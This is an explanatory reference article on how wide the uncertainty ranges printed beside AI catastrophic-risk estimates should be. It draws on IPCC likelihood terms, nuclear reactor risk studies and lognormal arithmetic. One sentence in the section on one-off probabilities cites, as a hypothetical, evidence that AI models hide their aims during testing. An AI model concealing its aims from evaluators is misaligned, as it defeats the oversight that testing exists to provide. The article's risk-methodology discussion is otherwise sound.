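# Choosing a standard credible-interval width for reported AI risk figures

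## What a range around a risk figure says

A quantitative risk assessment estimates how often a harmful event will happen, or how likely it is to happen at all. For rare and severe events, assessors have few or no past cases to count, and their estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so they usually print a range beside the figure. The width of that range is a matter of custom. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls a range "likely" when it judges the range at least 66% probable to contain the true value, while reactor engineers print the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90% of the probability. Studies of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have no settled custom, so their ranges are hard to compare.

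Suppose such a study puts the frequency of a catastrophic accident at "1 in 10,000 a year, range 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000". The assessors have not said how likely they think it is that the true frequency lies within that range. If they meant 90%, and split the rest evenly between the two ends, they see a 5% chance that the true frequency is above 1 in 1,000 a year. If they meant 66%, that chance is 17%, and if they meant 50%, it is 25%. A regulator who regards anything above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable would want to know which percentage they meant.

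The wording also doesn't specify what kind of estimate 1 in 10,000 is. "Best estimate" has at least three common meanings, and for rare events the resulting figures can differ by more than a factor of ten.

### The terms and a worked example

A percentile is the value below which a stated percentage of the probability lies. The median is the 50th percentile, so the assessors think the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. The mode is the most probable value, where the curve peaks. In a symmetrical distribution with one peak, the median, mean and mode are equal. Uncertainty about rare events is seldom symmetrical, because a frequency can't be below zero but can be many times higher than the best guess.

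Assessors often describe such a quantity with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. This suits people who think in multiples ("ten times more or ten times less") rather than in plus-or-minus amounts. A quantity is also approximately lognormal when it is the product of many independent uncertain factors, as an accident frequency often is.

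The printed figure becomes definite once its assessors add three facts: the distribution is lognormal, 1 in 10,000 is the median, and the two ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The spread then follows by arithmetic. On a normal curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. Reactor studies usually state the same spread as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median, which here is 10. (For a lognormal distribution the median divided by the 5th percentile gives the same number.) With median *m* and log standard deviation *σ*, the mean is *m*·exp(*σ*²/2) and the mode is *m*·exp(−*σ*²), which gives these values:

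| Quantity | Frequency per year | Roughly | Probability below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| Mode | 0.000014 | 1 in 71,000 | 8% |
| Median | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Mean | 0.00027 | 1 in 3,750 | 76% |
| 95th percentile | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

The mean is about 19 times the mode, and an assessor could defend either as the best estimate. The mean is so high because values above the 95th percentile contribute about 40% of it. A reader cannot guess which number the assessors meant and correct for it afterwards. If 1 in 10,000 were the mean of a lognormal distribution with the same error factor, the median would be about 1 in 27,000 and the 95th percentile about 1 in 2,700.

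Proper labels take little space. A worked example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts with how often plants lose outside power, giving a figure of 0.036 a year, labelled as the mean, with a 90% interval of 0.0046 to 0.092 beside it. These labels and numbers are enough for a reader to reconstruct most of what the analysts believed.

### Which kind of interval

A credible interval is a range that, given the assessor's evidence and model, contains an uncertain quantity with a stated probability, called the coverage level. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), uses "coverage interval" as its main term for this range and "credible interval" as a synonym, and advises against calling it a confidence interval.

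The advice makes sense because a confidence interval comes from applying a procedure to data. If people repeatedly gathered new data, a 90% procedure would produce intervals that contain the true value nine times in ten. That 90% is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. In the NRC example, equipment failed to start once in 75 demands. From those data alone, the standard exact method gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 6.2% for the chance of failure per demand. The analysts combined the same data with experience from across the industry and got a 90% credible interval of 0.13% to 1.8%. This interval is much narrower because it also uses the industry data, so a reader who distrusts those data has reason to distrust the narrowing.

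Data alone are almost no use for putting a range around the risk of a catastrophe. Bringing a 95% upper confidence limit down to 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years of operation without an accident. A range around a catastrophic AI risk figure is therefore nearly always a credible interval, whatever it is called, and it depends on the model and judgement of the people who produced it.

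Many different credible intervals can have the same coverage. Under the OIML guide's method, a 90% interval can start at any percentile from 0 to 10 and end 90 percentage points higher. Starting at the 5th percentile gives the central interval, which leaves 5% of the probability in each tail. Another starting point gives the shortest 90% interval. In the worked example, the central interval runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the shortest runs from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 1,700. Nearly all of the excluded 10% lies above the upper end of the shortest interval, so a reader who took that end for the 95th percentile would put the chance of a higher risk at 5% when it is nearly 10%.

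The shortest interval also depends on the scale. If the assessors work with the logarithm of the frequency, their shortest interval is the central one. Percentiles mark the same frequencies on either scale, which is a good practical reason to report central intervals for quantities that range over factors of ten. Neither kind of interval has to be centred on the reported figure, as JCGM, the joint committee of metrology bodies that wrote the guide, notes in a separate definition. Averaging the two ends of the interval in the worked example gives about 1 in 2,000, which is neither the median nor the mean.

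### Whether a probability needs a range

So far the uncertain quantity has been a frequency, a number of events per year. Many AI risk figures are instead probabilities of something that can happen at most once. Some people object to putting a range around such a figure because a probability already expresses uncertainty, which makes the range redundant at best. *Ranges of Probabilities*, an online dialogue between two invented forecasters, illustrates this objection. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning an election, and Bob gives 30% to 43%. Alice argues that Bob's range reduces to its mean, because if he had to name odds for a bet and let her choose either side, he would name 36.5 to 63.5, as she would.

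Nuclear risk analysts met a version of this decades earlier. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) observed that anyone who presents a risk curve (a plot of the probability of damage at or above each level) is soon asked, "How confident are you in the curve?" The curve already states a degree of confidence, so the questioner seems to be asking how confident the analyst is in that confidence. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the question looks unanswerable in this form, but they thought there was something sensible behind it.

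They resolved this by separating two ideas that share the word "probability". They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, which is in principle a measurable number, and kept "probability" for a degree of belief. They set the scale for probability with a lottery. Giving something a probability of 0.632 means being as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. An analyst can then imagine running the plant, or taking whatever course of action is in question, a very large number of times and counting how often the accident happens. Nobody has done the count, so the analyst is unsure of its result and can put a probability distribution on it, as on any other unknown number. Confidence "in the curve" then means, for example, that the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency is no higher than the distribution's 90th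 percentile.

Alice's single number survives all this. Kaplan and Garrick showed, with a coin whose bias is unknown, that averaging over the distribution gives back one probability for the next toss:

P(next trial) = ∫ *φ* p(*φ*) d*φ*,

where *φ* is the frequency and p(*φ*) the analyst's distribution for it. In the worked example this average is the mean, so the probability of an accident next year is about 2.7 in 10,000. (At this size the gap between a yearly frequency and the probability of at least one accident in the year is negligible.) Those who insist on a single number are right that one exists. It just isn't the 1 in 10,000 printed in the middle.

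A single number does leave out how the assessor's belief would change with experience. Suppose one assessor is certain that the frequency is 2.7 in 10,000 a year, and a colleague holds the full lognormal distribution with that mean. They would accept the same bets on an accident next year. If an accident occurs, the certain assessor has no reason to revise the frequency, while the colleague's expected frequency rises about sevenfold, to 1.9 in 1,000. They would also bet differently on a larger exposure, such as 100 systems that run for ten years and share one unknown frequency. The certain assessor would give a 23% chance of at least one accident, and the colleague 17%.

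This reply depends on repetition, and some events do not repeat. Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, argued that once a one-off event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is one or zero, and no observation can show that it had "really" been 30% or 43%. Nor can a single outcome distinguish a two-stage lottery, which first draws a probability and then an outcome, from a one-stage lottery. Kaplan seems to have accepted something close to this. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, listed three formats for likelihood: a frequency where a situation repeats, a plain probability for a "one shot" situation such as a mission to Mars, and a distribution over frequency where the situation repeats at least in thought. He preferred the third format as the most general.

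The words "at least in thought" matter a lot for AI. Cyberattacks that use AI models recur, so it is natural to give them a yearly frequency, but the permanent loss of human control over AI systems could happen only once. To define a frequency for that loss, an assessor has to imagine the coming decades running many times and decide what stays the same in each run. If every physical detail stays the same, the frequency is presumably close to zero or one. If only the broad facts stay the same, it could be anything in between, so two assessors who fix different facts are estimating different quantities.

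Pearl thought that a range on a one-off probability is meaningful, and that ordinary probability theory could already express it without a second layer of probabilities. In his interpretation, which he took from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, the range describes how far the assessor's belief would move if certain open questions were settled. In his example, an assessor gives a 50% chance of heads to each of two coins, one from the street and one from a crooked gambler's basement. For the gambler's coin, the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that it is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it does so 40% of the time. The range of 40% to 60% shows where the assessor's probability of heads could move on learning the truth about the coin.

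The width of the range then depends on which open questions count. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move the probability to 100%, but knowing that the bell exists makes nobody less sure of the 50%. Pearl therefore excluded an event's own consequences, along with the detailed physics of the toss, which nobody can measure in ordinary life. De Finetti had already warned that a clever choice of questions can produce any spread around the same probability. If an AI developer reports "2%, range 0.5% to 8%" for a one-off catastrophe, readers therefore learn little from the range unless the developer also states what would move the figure to 8%, such as the failure of a particular safeguard or evidence that models can hide their aims during testing.

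Ranges can also record disagreement between models or between people, which is easy to confuse with an individual's doubt. If ten experts all name 1 in 10,000 but each allows for an error of a factor of ten, their best estimates have no spread, yet all their credible intervals are wide. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, combines both sources of spread. It estimates each parameter of a risk model as a mode with a range labelled a confidence interval, fits distributions to the experts' uncertainty, and draws random samples across experts and parameters (a Monte Carlo simulation). The result mixes each expert's own doubt with the differences between experts, so its percentiles can serve as a credible interval only if one treats the panel as a single assessor. The central estimate for each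 parameter is also a mode, which in the worked example is one-seventh of the median.

Some published ranges are predefined categories. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that where AI hazards have no track record, assessors should estimate within coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than give precise point probabilities. That seems a fair response to thin evidence, but the edges of a band are set before anyone makes an estimate, and picking a band does not by itself give it a coverage level. In the worked example, the bands from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 each hold 45% of the probability. No band one order of magnitude wide, wherever it starts, holds more than 59%.

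## The IPCC's likely and very likely ranges

The IPCC reviews published climate research for governments. Scientists from many disciplines write its reports and have different habits for expressing doubt, so the IPCC gives them all the same written guidance. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale that gives "likely" and "very likely" fixed meanings, and the Sixth Assessment Report uses the same scale.

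### The scale and the rules for using it

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms with an asterisk are optional extras. Authors can attach any of these terms to an event, such as warming of more than 2°C, or to the claim that a quantity lies between two values. The second use produces a "likely range" or a "very likely range".

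Several of the categories overlap. An outcome with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely, because "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries are "fuzzy", so 65% and 67% are not sharply different. They also warn authors against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They prefer that authors with enough information give the full probability distribution, or a numerical probability such as 90–95%, instead of these terms.

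The IPCC has a second measure, confidence, for how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings, with some flexibility, into one of five grades from very low to very high. The grades no longer have numbers attached. The IPCC's previous guidance (2005) defined high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and medium confidence as about 5 in 10. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, advised against using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (AR4 and AR5 are the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports), the heads of its working groups cited the purely qualitative grades as their response to this advice.

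A range described as "likely (high confidence)" has a coverage level of at least 66%. High confidence does not raise that figure, and the IPCC does not specify any amount by which medium confidence would lower it.

How much authors may claim depends on what they know, and the 2010 guidance distinguishes six cases:

- **A.** The processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them. Authors rate only the evidence and the agreement.
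- **B.** Authors know the direction of a change but not its size. They give a confidence grade if they can.
- **C.** Authors know the order of magnitude. Again they give a confidence grade if they can.
- **D.** Authors can give a range. They attach a likelihood or probability to it when possible, and otherwise only a confidence grade.
- **E.** Authors can give a probability for an event or a range of outcomes. They state it, and their confidence should be high or very high.
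- **F.** Authors have a full distribution. They draw it or list some of its percentiles, and their confidence should again be high or very high.

In every case authors must also leave a "traceable account" in the chapter, which describes the evidence and how they judged it.

Under these rules, an estimate to the nearest factor of ten, like the coarse bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for AI hazards, would fall under case C and carry no probability. More surprisingly, authors in case D can give a range with a confidence grade but no coverage level. The IPCC's 2005 rules were a little tighter. They required upper and lower bounds or the 5th and 95th percentiles in case D, and named the same percentiles for case F. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the percentiles from both cases and asked in case F for "a range of percentiles", which let authors choose the width.

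### What a likely range leaves open

"Likely" means a probability of 66% or more, so a likely range has at least 66% coverage, but its exact coverage is unspecified. Treating its ends as the 17th and 83rd percentiles assumes that the coverage is exactly 66% and that the remaining 34% is split evenly between the tails. The definition supports neither assumption.

Suppose the assessors in the previous section's example call their range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year "likely" in the IPCC's sense. The chance that the true frequency is above 1 in 1,000 could then be anything from zero to 34%. It would be 17%, as before, if the range were a central 66% interval. It would be 34% if the assessors gave the range a 66% probability and ruled out any frequency below it, and 2.5% if they used "likely" to describe a central 95% interval. If they call the range "very likely" instead, the chance could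 be anything from zero to 10%.

Authors can close this gap by describing the tails, as Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage them to do. They argue that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. They ask authors who give a range to report the probability of values outside it "if appropriate", and authors who have a distribution to quantify its tails as far as possible. Both requests are qualified, but there is a strong reason to follow them. In the lognormal example, values above the 83rd percentile contribute about two-thirds of the mean, so most of the expected harm would come from frequencies above the upper end of a central 66% interval.

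Where policy depends on a limit, the IPCC sometimes gives the probability of staying below that limit instead of a range. The *Summary for Policymakers* for the physical-science part of the Fifth Assessment (2013) gives ceilings on total carbon dioxide emissions since 1861–1880 that would keep warming from carbon dioxide alone under 2°C. The ceiling is about 1,210 billion tonnes of carbon for a probability above 50%, and about 1,000 billion for a probability above 66%. A government can act on these figures without guessing how the probability outside a range is split between its two ends.

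### Climate sensitivity in two assessments

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the global warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It is a good test of the scale because the IPCC has estimated it repeatedly and has changed how it reports the estimate. The middle column below shows the IPCC's 2013 figures, and the right column shows those from the *Summary for Policymakers* of the Sixth Assessment (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021).

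| | Fifth Assessment | Sixth Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | none | 3°C |
| Likely range (at least 66%) | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 2.5 to 4°C |
| Very likely range (at least 90%) | none | 2 to 5°C |
| Separate statements on the tails | below 1°C: at most 5%; above 6°C: at most 10% | none |

In 2013 the IPCC gave no best estimate of climate sensitivity because the lines of evidence and the studies did not agree on one. It also gave no two-sided very likely range, but readers can work out a wider interval from its two statements about the tails. If at most 5% of the probability lies below 1°C and at most 10% lies above 6°C, at least 85% lies between them. The chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C is still unclear and could be anything up to 34%.

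The IPCC had high confidence in its statement about values below 1°C but only medium confidence in the one about values above 6°C. The medium grade departs from case E, which calls for high confidence in a stated probability. The IPCC printed the lower grade, so readers knew that the limit on the dangerous side was the weaker one. But they could not know how far to move from 10%, because the grades have no numerical values.

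Ranges can mislead readers when their labels are missing. Between 2013 and the Sixth Assessment in 2021, the likely range for climate sensitivity halved in width, from 3 degrees to 1.5. The 2013 likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the 2021 very likely range was 2 to 5°C. Someone who saw only those two ranges, without labels, would think that eight years of research had raised the estimate by half a degree and made it no more precise, since both are three degrees wide. Allan and colleagues based the new assessment on the understanding of climate processes, the instrumental record, evidence of past climates, and relations in models between measurable features of the climate and its sensitivity.

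The newer ranges are also lopsided. The likely range runs from half a degree below the best estimate to one degree above it, and the very likely range runs from one degree below to two above. As in 2013, the IPCC's confidence in the two ends differs, with high confidence in the 2°C end and medium confidence in the 5°C end.

### Why a 5–95% model spread was only "likely"

To project warming, research groups run their climate models on the same scenario and compare the results. For the highest-emission scenario of the Fifth Assessment, the models gave an average warming of 3.7°C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 2.6 and 4.8°C. The IPCC called this range likely rather than very likely, even though it encloses 90% of the spread in the model results. It did the same for the corresponding sea-level range of 0.45 to 0.82 metres.

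In a note to its table of projections, the IPCC attributed this to "additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in models". The percentiles describe how much existing models differ from one another. If the models share a mistake or leave out the same process, the true value can lie outside the whole spread, however many models are included. The 2013 projections had at least one such known omission. The scenarios fixed the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide, so the temperature spread did not include uncertainty about how much of the emitted gas land and ocean would absorb. For sea level, the IPCC had to treat rapid changes in the ice sheets as largely independent of the scenario, because nobody knew enough to quantify the dependence.

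Assessors can allow for such omissions by widening the range and keeping the 90%, or by keeping the range and claiming less coverage. The IPCC did the second here, which on a normal curve amounts to stretching the spread by a factor of about 1.7. This lets anyone trace 2.6 and 4.8°C back to the model output, whereas wider ends would have come from judgement alone. But the size of the correction is crude, because the IPCC did not calculate that the coverage should be 66%, and its scale has no step between 66% and 90%. The correction is also large in the tail that matters most. The model spread puts 5% of the probability above 4.8°C, while the assessed range allows up to 34%, or 17% if the remainder splits evenly.

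The IPCC did not always handle model results in this way. For 2016–2035 it changed the numbers themselves, giving a likely range of 0.3 to 0.7°C, lower than the models' 5–95% range. For the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, it reported raw model results, such as a weakening of 11% (1 to 24%) in the lowest-emission scenario. A footnote identifies those figures as model spread, and they have no assessed coverage.

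In 2021 Allan and colleagues gave a "very likely" range for warming that was almost the same width as the "likely" range from 2013. For their very high emissions scenario, the 2021 range was 3.3 to 5.7°C for 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900. That is a width of 2.4 degrees, against 2.2 in 2013. The scenarios and baselines differ from those of 2013, so the ends of the ranges are not directly comparable, but the widths roughly are.

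New evidence from outside the models probably explains most of this. For the first time in an IPCC report, the authors combined the model projections with a check on how well the models had simulated past warming and with the separate assessment of climate sensitivity. The check was needed because the newer models' sensitivities spanned more than the assessed very likely range and averaged higher than the best estimate. Many other quantities had no equally robust method.

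### The Sixth Assessment's default and its exceptions

The default interval width in the Sixth Assessment is 90%. Allan and colleagues state in a footnote that numbers in square brackets are the "very likely range, or 90% interval" unless otherwise noted. The Fifth Assessment already had a similar rule for square brackets, so the change in 2021 was that the main temperature projections used the same interval width as the measurements.

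The footnote also blurs the distinction between "very likely", which means anything from 90% to 100% on the scale, and a 90% interval, which has a coverage of 90%. It evidently treats the minimum as the nominal value, as most readers would anyway. It does not state that 5% lies in each tail.

A default width helps only if readers can easily see the exceptions. In the Fifth Assessment, the IPCC wrote that the heat gained by the upper ocean between 1971 and 2010 was "likely 17 [15 to 19]", in units of 10²² joules. The square brackets indicate 90% but "likely" indicates 66%, so a reader cannot tell which the IPCC meant.

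In the Sixth Assessment, the exceptions are clearly labelled but appear close to ranges that follow the rule. One figure shows observed warming by 2010–2019 and the human contribution to it in neighbouring panels. The bars for observed warming have very likely ranges, and the bars for its causes have likely ranges. Observed warming was 1.06°C, with a 90% interval of 0.88 to 1.21°C, and human-caused warming was 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The second range is already wider, and it would be wider still at 90%. Anyone who compares the bars without reading the caption will underestimate how much less certain the human contribution is.

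Sea level is the most important exception. Allan and colleagues estimated that the sea rose by 0.20 metres between 1901 and 2018, with a 90% interval of 0.15 to 0.25 metres. They gave only likely ranges for future rise, such as 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, with medium confidence. They explained that some of the processes involved, especially the possible instability of ice sheets, are so uncertain that their probability distribution is hard to estimate. The IPCC had reached a similar view in 2013, when it found too little evidence to judge the probability of any particular level above the likely range.

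The IPCC's 2021 report states, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. It gives this statement in place of a 95th percentile. The report's chart shows the rise as a dashed line, which follows the 83rd percentile of projections that include the uncertain ice-sheet processes. According to the caption, the line is not part of a likely range.

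It seems right not to print a 95th percentile that nobody can defend. But leaving it out is a problem for people who build sea walls. They most need to know about rises between 1 and 2 metres, and the published range allows any probability up to 34% for a rise above 1.01 metres. Assessors of rare catastrophes face a similar problem, since they usually have the least evidence about the upper tail.

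### Words, percentages and readers

A fixed scale helps only readers who know it. In 2005 the IPCC told its authors that people may interpret words such as "probable" and "likely" very differently unless they also see the corresponding numbers. In the same guidance, it cited work by Patt and Schrag and by Patt and Dessai to warn that readers may adjust the meaning of a likelihood term according to how serious the outcome seems. Mastrandrea and colleagues repeated this warning in 2010. If so, "very unlikely" could suggest one probability for a minor change in rainfall and another for the collapse of an ice sheet, although the scale defines it the same way for both. This is a good reason to be wary of verbal terms for catastrophic risks.

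The InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC give probabilities in numbers as well as words. The IPCC replied that it would show the definitions more often, and that its new guidance encouraged percentiles and full distributions where possible. In the 2021 summary, terms such as "likely" are defined in a footnote to the introduction and then appear in italics, usually without a percentage. Someone who turns straight to the page on sea level will find a range labelled "likely", and will have to know or look up that the word means a probability of at least 66%.

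Wording affects how people judge a probability even when it is given as a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people judge a 10% chance of dying more harshly than a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest that authors consider giving both. A range can also be stated both ways. The 2013 finding that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C also means there was up to a one-in-three chance that it was outside that range.

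## Nuclear risk assessment: 5th and 95th percentiles, and the mean

Reactor engineers have estimated the frequency of catastrophic accidents for half a century. Their main figure is the core damage frequency, the number of times a year that a plant's nuclear fuel would overheat badly enough to damage the reactor core. They estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models the sequences of events that could lead to an accident. Assessors who print percentiles for this frequency often choose the 5th and 95th, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of answers to common questions by staff of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The coverage level is exactly 90%, which avoids the ambiguity of the IPCC's "at least 66%". But when American regulators compare a plant with a numerical guideline, they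 begin with the mean.

The practice goes back to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first comprehensive reactor PRA. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen produced the study, which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400.

### From failure rates to a core damage frequency

Core damage happens too rarely for anyone to estimate its frequency by counting cases, but pumps, valves and generators fail fairly often. Rasmussen's team estimated the frequency of core damage from the failure rates of these parts, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree traces the failure of a system back to failures of its parts and mistakes by its operators.

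Together the trees give a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause core damage, but would not do so if any one of them were missing. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, uses the standard approximation for rare events, which adds up the frequencies of all the cut sets:

core damage frequency ≈ Σ *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

Here *f* is the yearly frequency of the disturbance that starts a cut set, and each *p* is the probability of one of the further failures in that set.

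Analysts often describe the uncertainty in each input with a lognormal distribution and an error factor. For example, if their median estimate is that a valve sticks once in 1,000 demands, with an error factor of 3, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 1 in 3,000 and 3 in 1,000, and the log standard deviation *σ* is 0.67.

In *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Martz, Beckman and colleagues tested several input distributions on fault trees for real safety systems. Lognormal inputs gave similar results to log-gamma and log-uniform ones, but the results depended on whether the inputs were symmetrical or skewed.

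Martz and colleagues also compared four ways of carrying the uncertainty from the inputs to the result, and Monte Carlo simulation worked best. In this method, a computer draws one value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts then sort the results to find the percentiles and average them to get the mean.

When analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, the computer should use the same draw for all of them. A station blackout, for example, happens when a plant loses outside power and its emergency diesel generators all fail. The NRC example in the first section of this reference put losses of outside power at 0.036 a year, and Deng gives a diesel generator an average probability of 1.9% of failing during a 24-hour run. For a plant with two generators, multiplying the averages gives 0.036 × 0.019 × 0.019,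 or about 1.3 blackouts in 100,000 years. But if the generators are of the same type, their failure rates are estimated from the same data, so an estimate that is too low for one is too low for the other. Using the same draw for both raises the mean to about 1.9 blackouts in 100,000 years.

Analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. It follows from the identity E(*X*²) = E(*X*)² + Var(*X*), where *X* is the uncertain failure probability that the two components share. Multiplying the averages gives only the first term on the right and omits the variance. For two pumps in Deng's paper, the correct mean is three times the product of the averages. For a lognormal *X*, this ratio is exp(*σ*²), which is 1.6 at an error factor of 3 and 7.1 at an error factor of 10. The median of the pair's joint failure probability is the same whether or not the components share a rate, so an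 analyst who reports only medians would not notice the mistake.

Simulation also adds error, because a limited number of draws can only approximate the mean and percentiles. Deng calculated how many simple random draws each statistic needs for the width of its 90% confidence interval to fall to 2% of its value. For a lognormal with an error factor of 10, the mean needs about 170,000 draws and the 95th percentile about 237,000. With an error factor of 3, they need about 16,500 and 54,000. More draws make these estimates more precise, but they don't narrow the interval between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which reflects what the analysts already believe.

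Adding many cut sets together narrows the 5th-to-95th range in relative terms. Siu and colleagues note that the range for a single type of accident can span several factors of ten, while the range for the whole plant is much narrower. If ten independent contributors of equal size each have an error factor of 10, their sum has an error factor of roughly 3, because high values for some tend to offset low values for others. This offsetting is weaker when the contributors depend on the same data.

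### The error bands of 1975

Rasmussen's team reported medians but no means, as the NRC observed in *Perspectives and Uses*, part of its 1990 follow-up study. Rasmussen's study soon met heavy criticism. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

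The reviewers thought that event trees and fault trees were sound tools and that the NRC should use them more, but they were much less happy with the numbers. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) said that they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much.

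Their reasons support both their certainty that the range was too narrow and their uncertainty about its centre. Many inputs were based on too little data, and the team had sometimes used the wrong statistical methods and carried uncertainties through the calculation inconsistently. The team also had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single cause such as a fire disables several safety systems at once. These problems all justify wider bands. Whether the central estimate was too high or too low overall was unclear, because the team had raised it by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, but may have lowered it through the treatment of common-cause failures.

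Even people who thought the study had exaggerated the risk agreed that its bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were too small by a factor of 13.

Bands that are too narrow distort a mean much more than a median. The mean of a lognormal distribution is 1.25 times the median at an error factor of 3, and 8.5 times the median at an error factor of 30. Assessors who discovered that their error factor should have been 30 instead of 3 would have to raise their mean nearly sevenfold, even if their median stayed the same. If a decision depends on the mean, overconfidence therefore makes the risk look lower.

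In January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings of Lewis and colleagues. It said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable, and it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It also told its staff to stop comparing the study's overall results with other risks unless they indicated how wide the uncertainty was and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in any estimate far below what experience can confirm.

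*The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the NRC's blog, quotes a former official who recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff". Two months after the decision, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Interest in PRA revived because the 1975 study had drawn attention to the kind of small coolant leak and operator error involved.

### NUREG-1150

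The NRC published the study's successor, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), in December 1990. It covers five American plants. The 1978 reviewers had called the peer review of WASH-1400 inadequate, and this time the NRC was more thorough. It published a draft for public comment in 1987, revised the analysis and the text, and put a second draft through two peer reviews in 1989.

In the *Perspectives and Uses* part of NUREG-1150, the NRC also drew a bar for each plant from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency and marked the median and mean on it. Each bar spans a factor of between 10 and 100. If the distributions were exactly lognormal, their error factors would be between about 3 and 10.

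Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi, had one of the lowest results. For accidents that begin inside the plant with equipment faults and similar events, its median was around 1 in a million a year and its 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. The NRC warned that the low median alone would be incomplete, since there was a real chance of a frequency ten times higher. The mean should also be marked separately, since at an error factor of 10 it would be 2.7 times the median, as in the first section's worked example.

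WASH-1400 had also studied two of the five plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC reconstructed distributions from the 1975 results to compare with the new ones. The new medians were lower at both plants, more clearly at Peach Bottom, but the old and new ranges overlapped considerably.

This overlap can't show whether the 1975 error bands were wide enough, because both the plants and the analysts' models changed in the fifteen years between the studies. Surry's owners connected several safety systems of its two reactors, so that either reactor could use the other's equipment. Analysts also learned that the seals on coolant pumps could fail, and they raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. At Surry, the improvements lowered the risk estimate by more than these findings raised it. A lower figure in 1990 might therefore reflect a safer plant, a better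 model or both.

### Which number decides

In *Perspectives and Uses*, the NRC argued against judging a plant by one number. It advised readers comparing a core damage frequency with a limit to find the share of the distribution below the limit, which is the probability that the plant meets it. It also advised comparing two plants by their entire distributions, not only their means.

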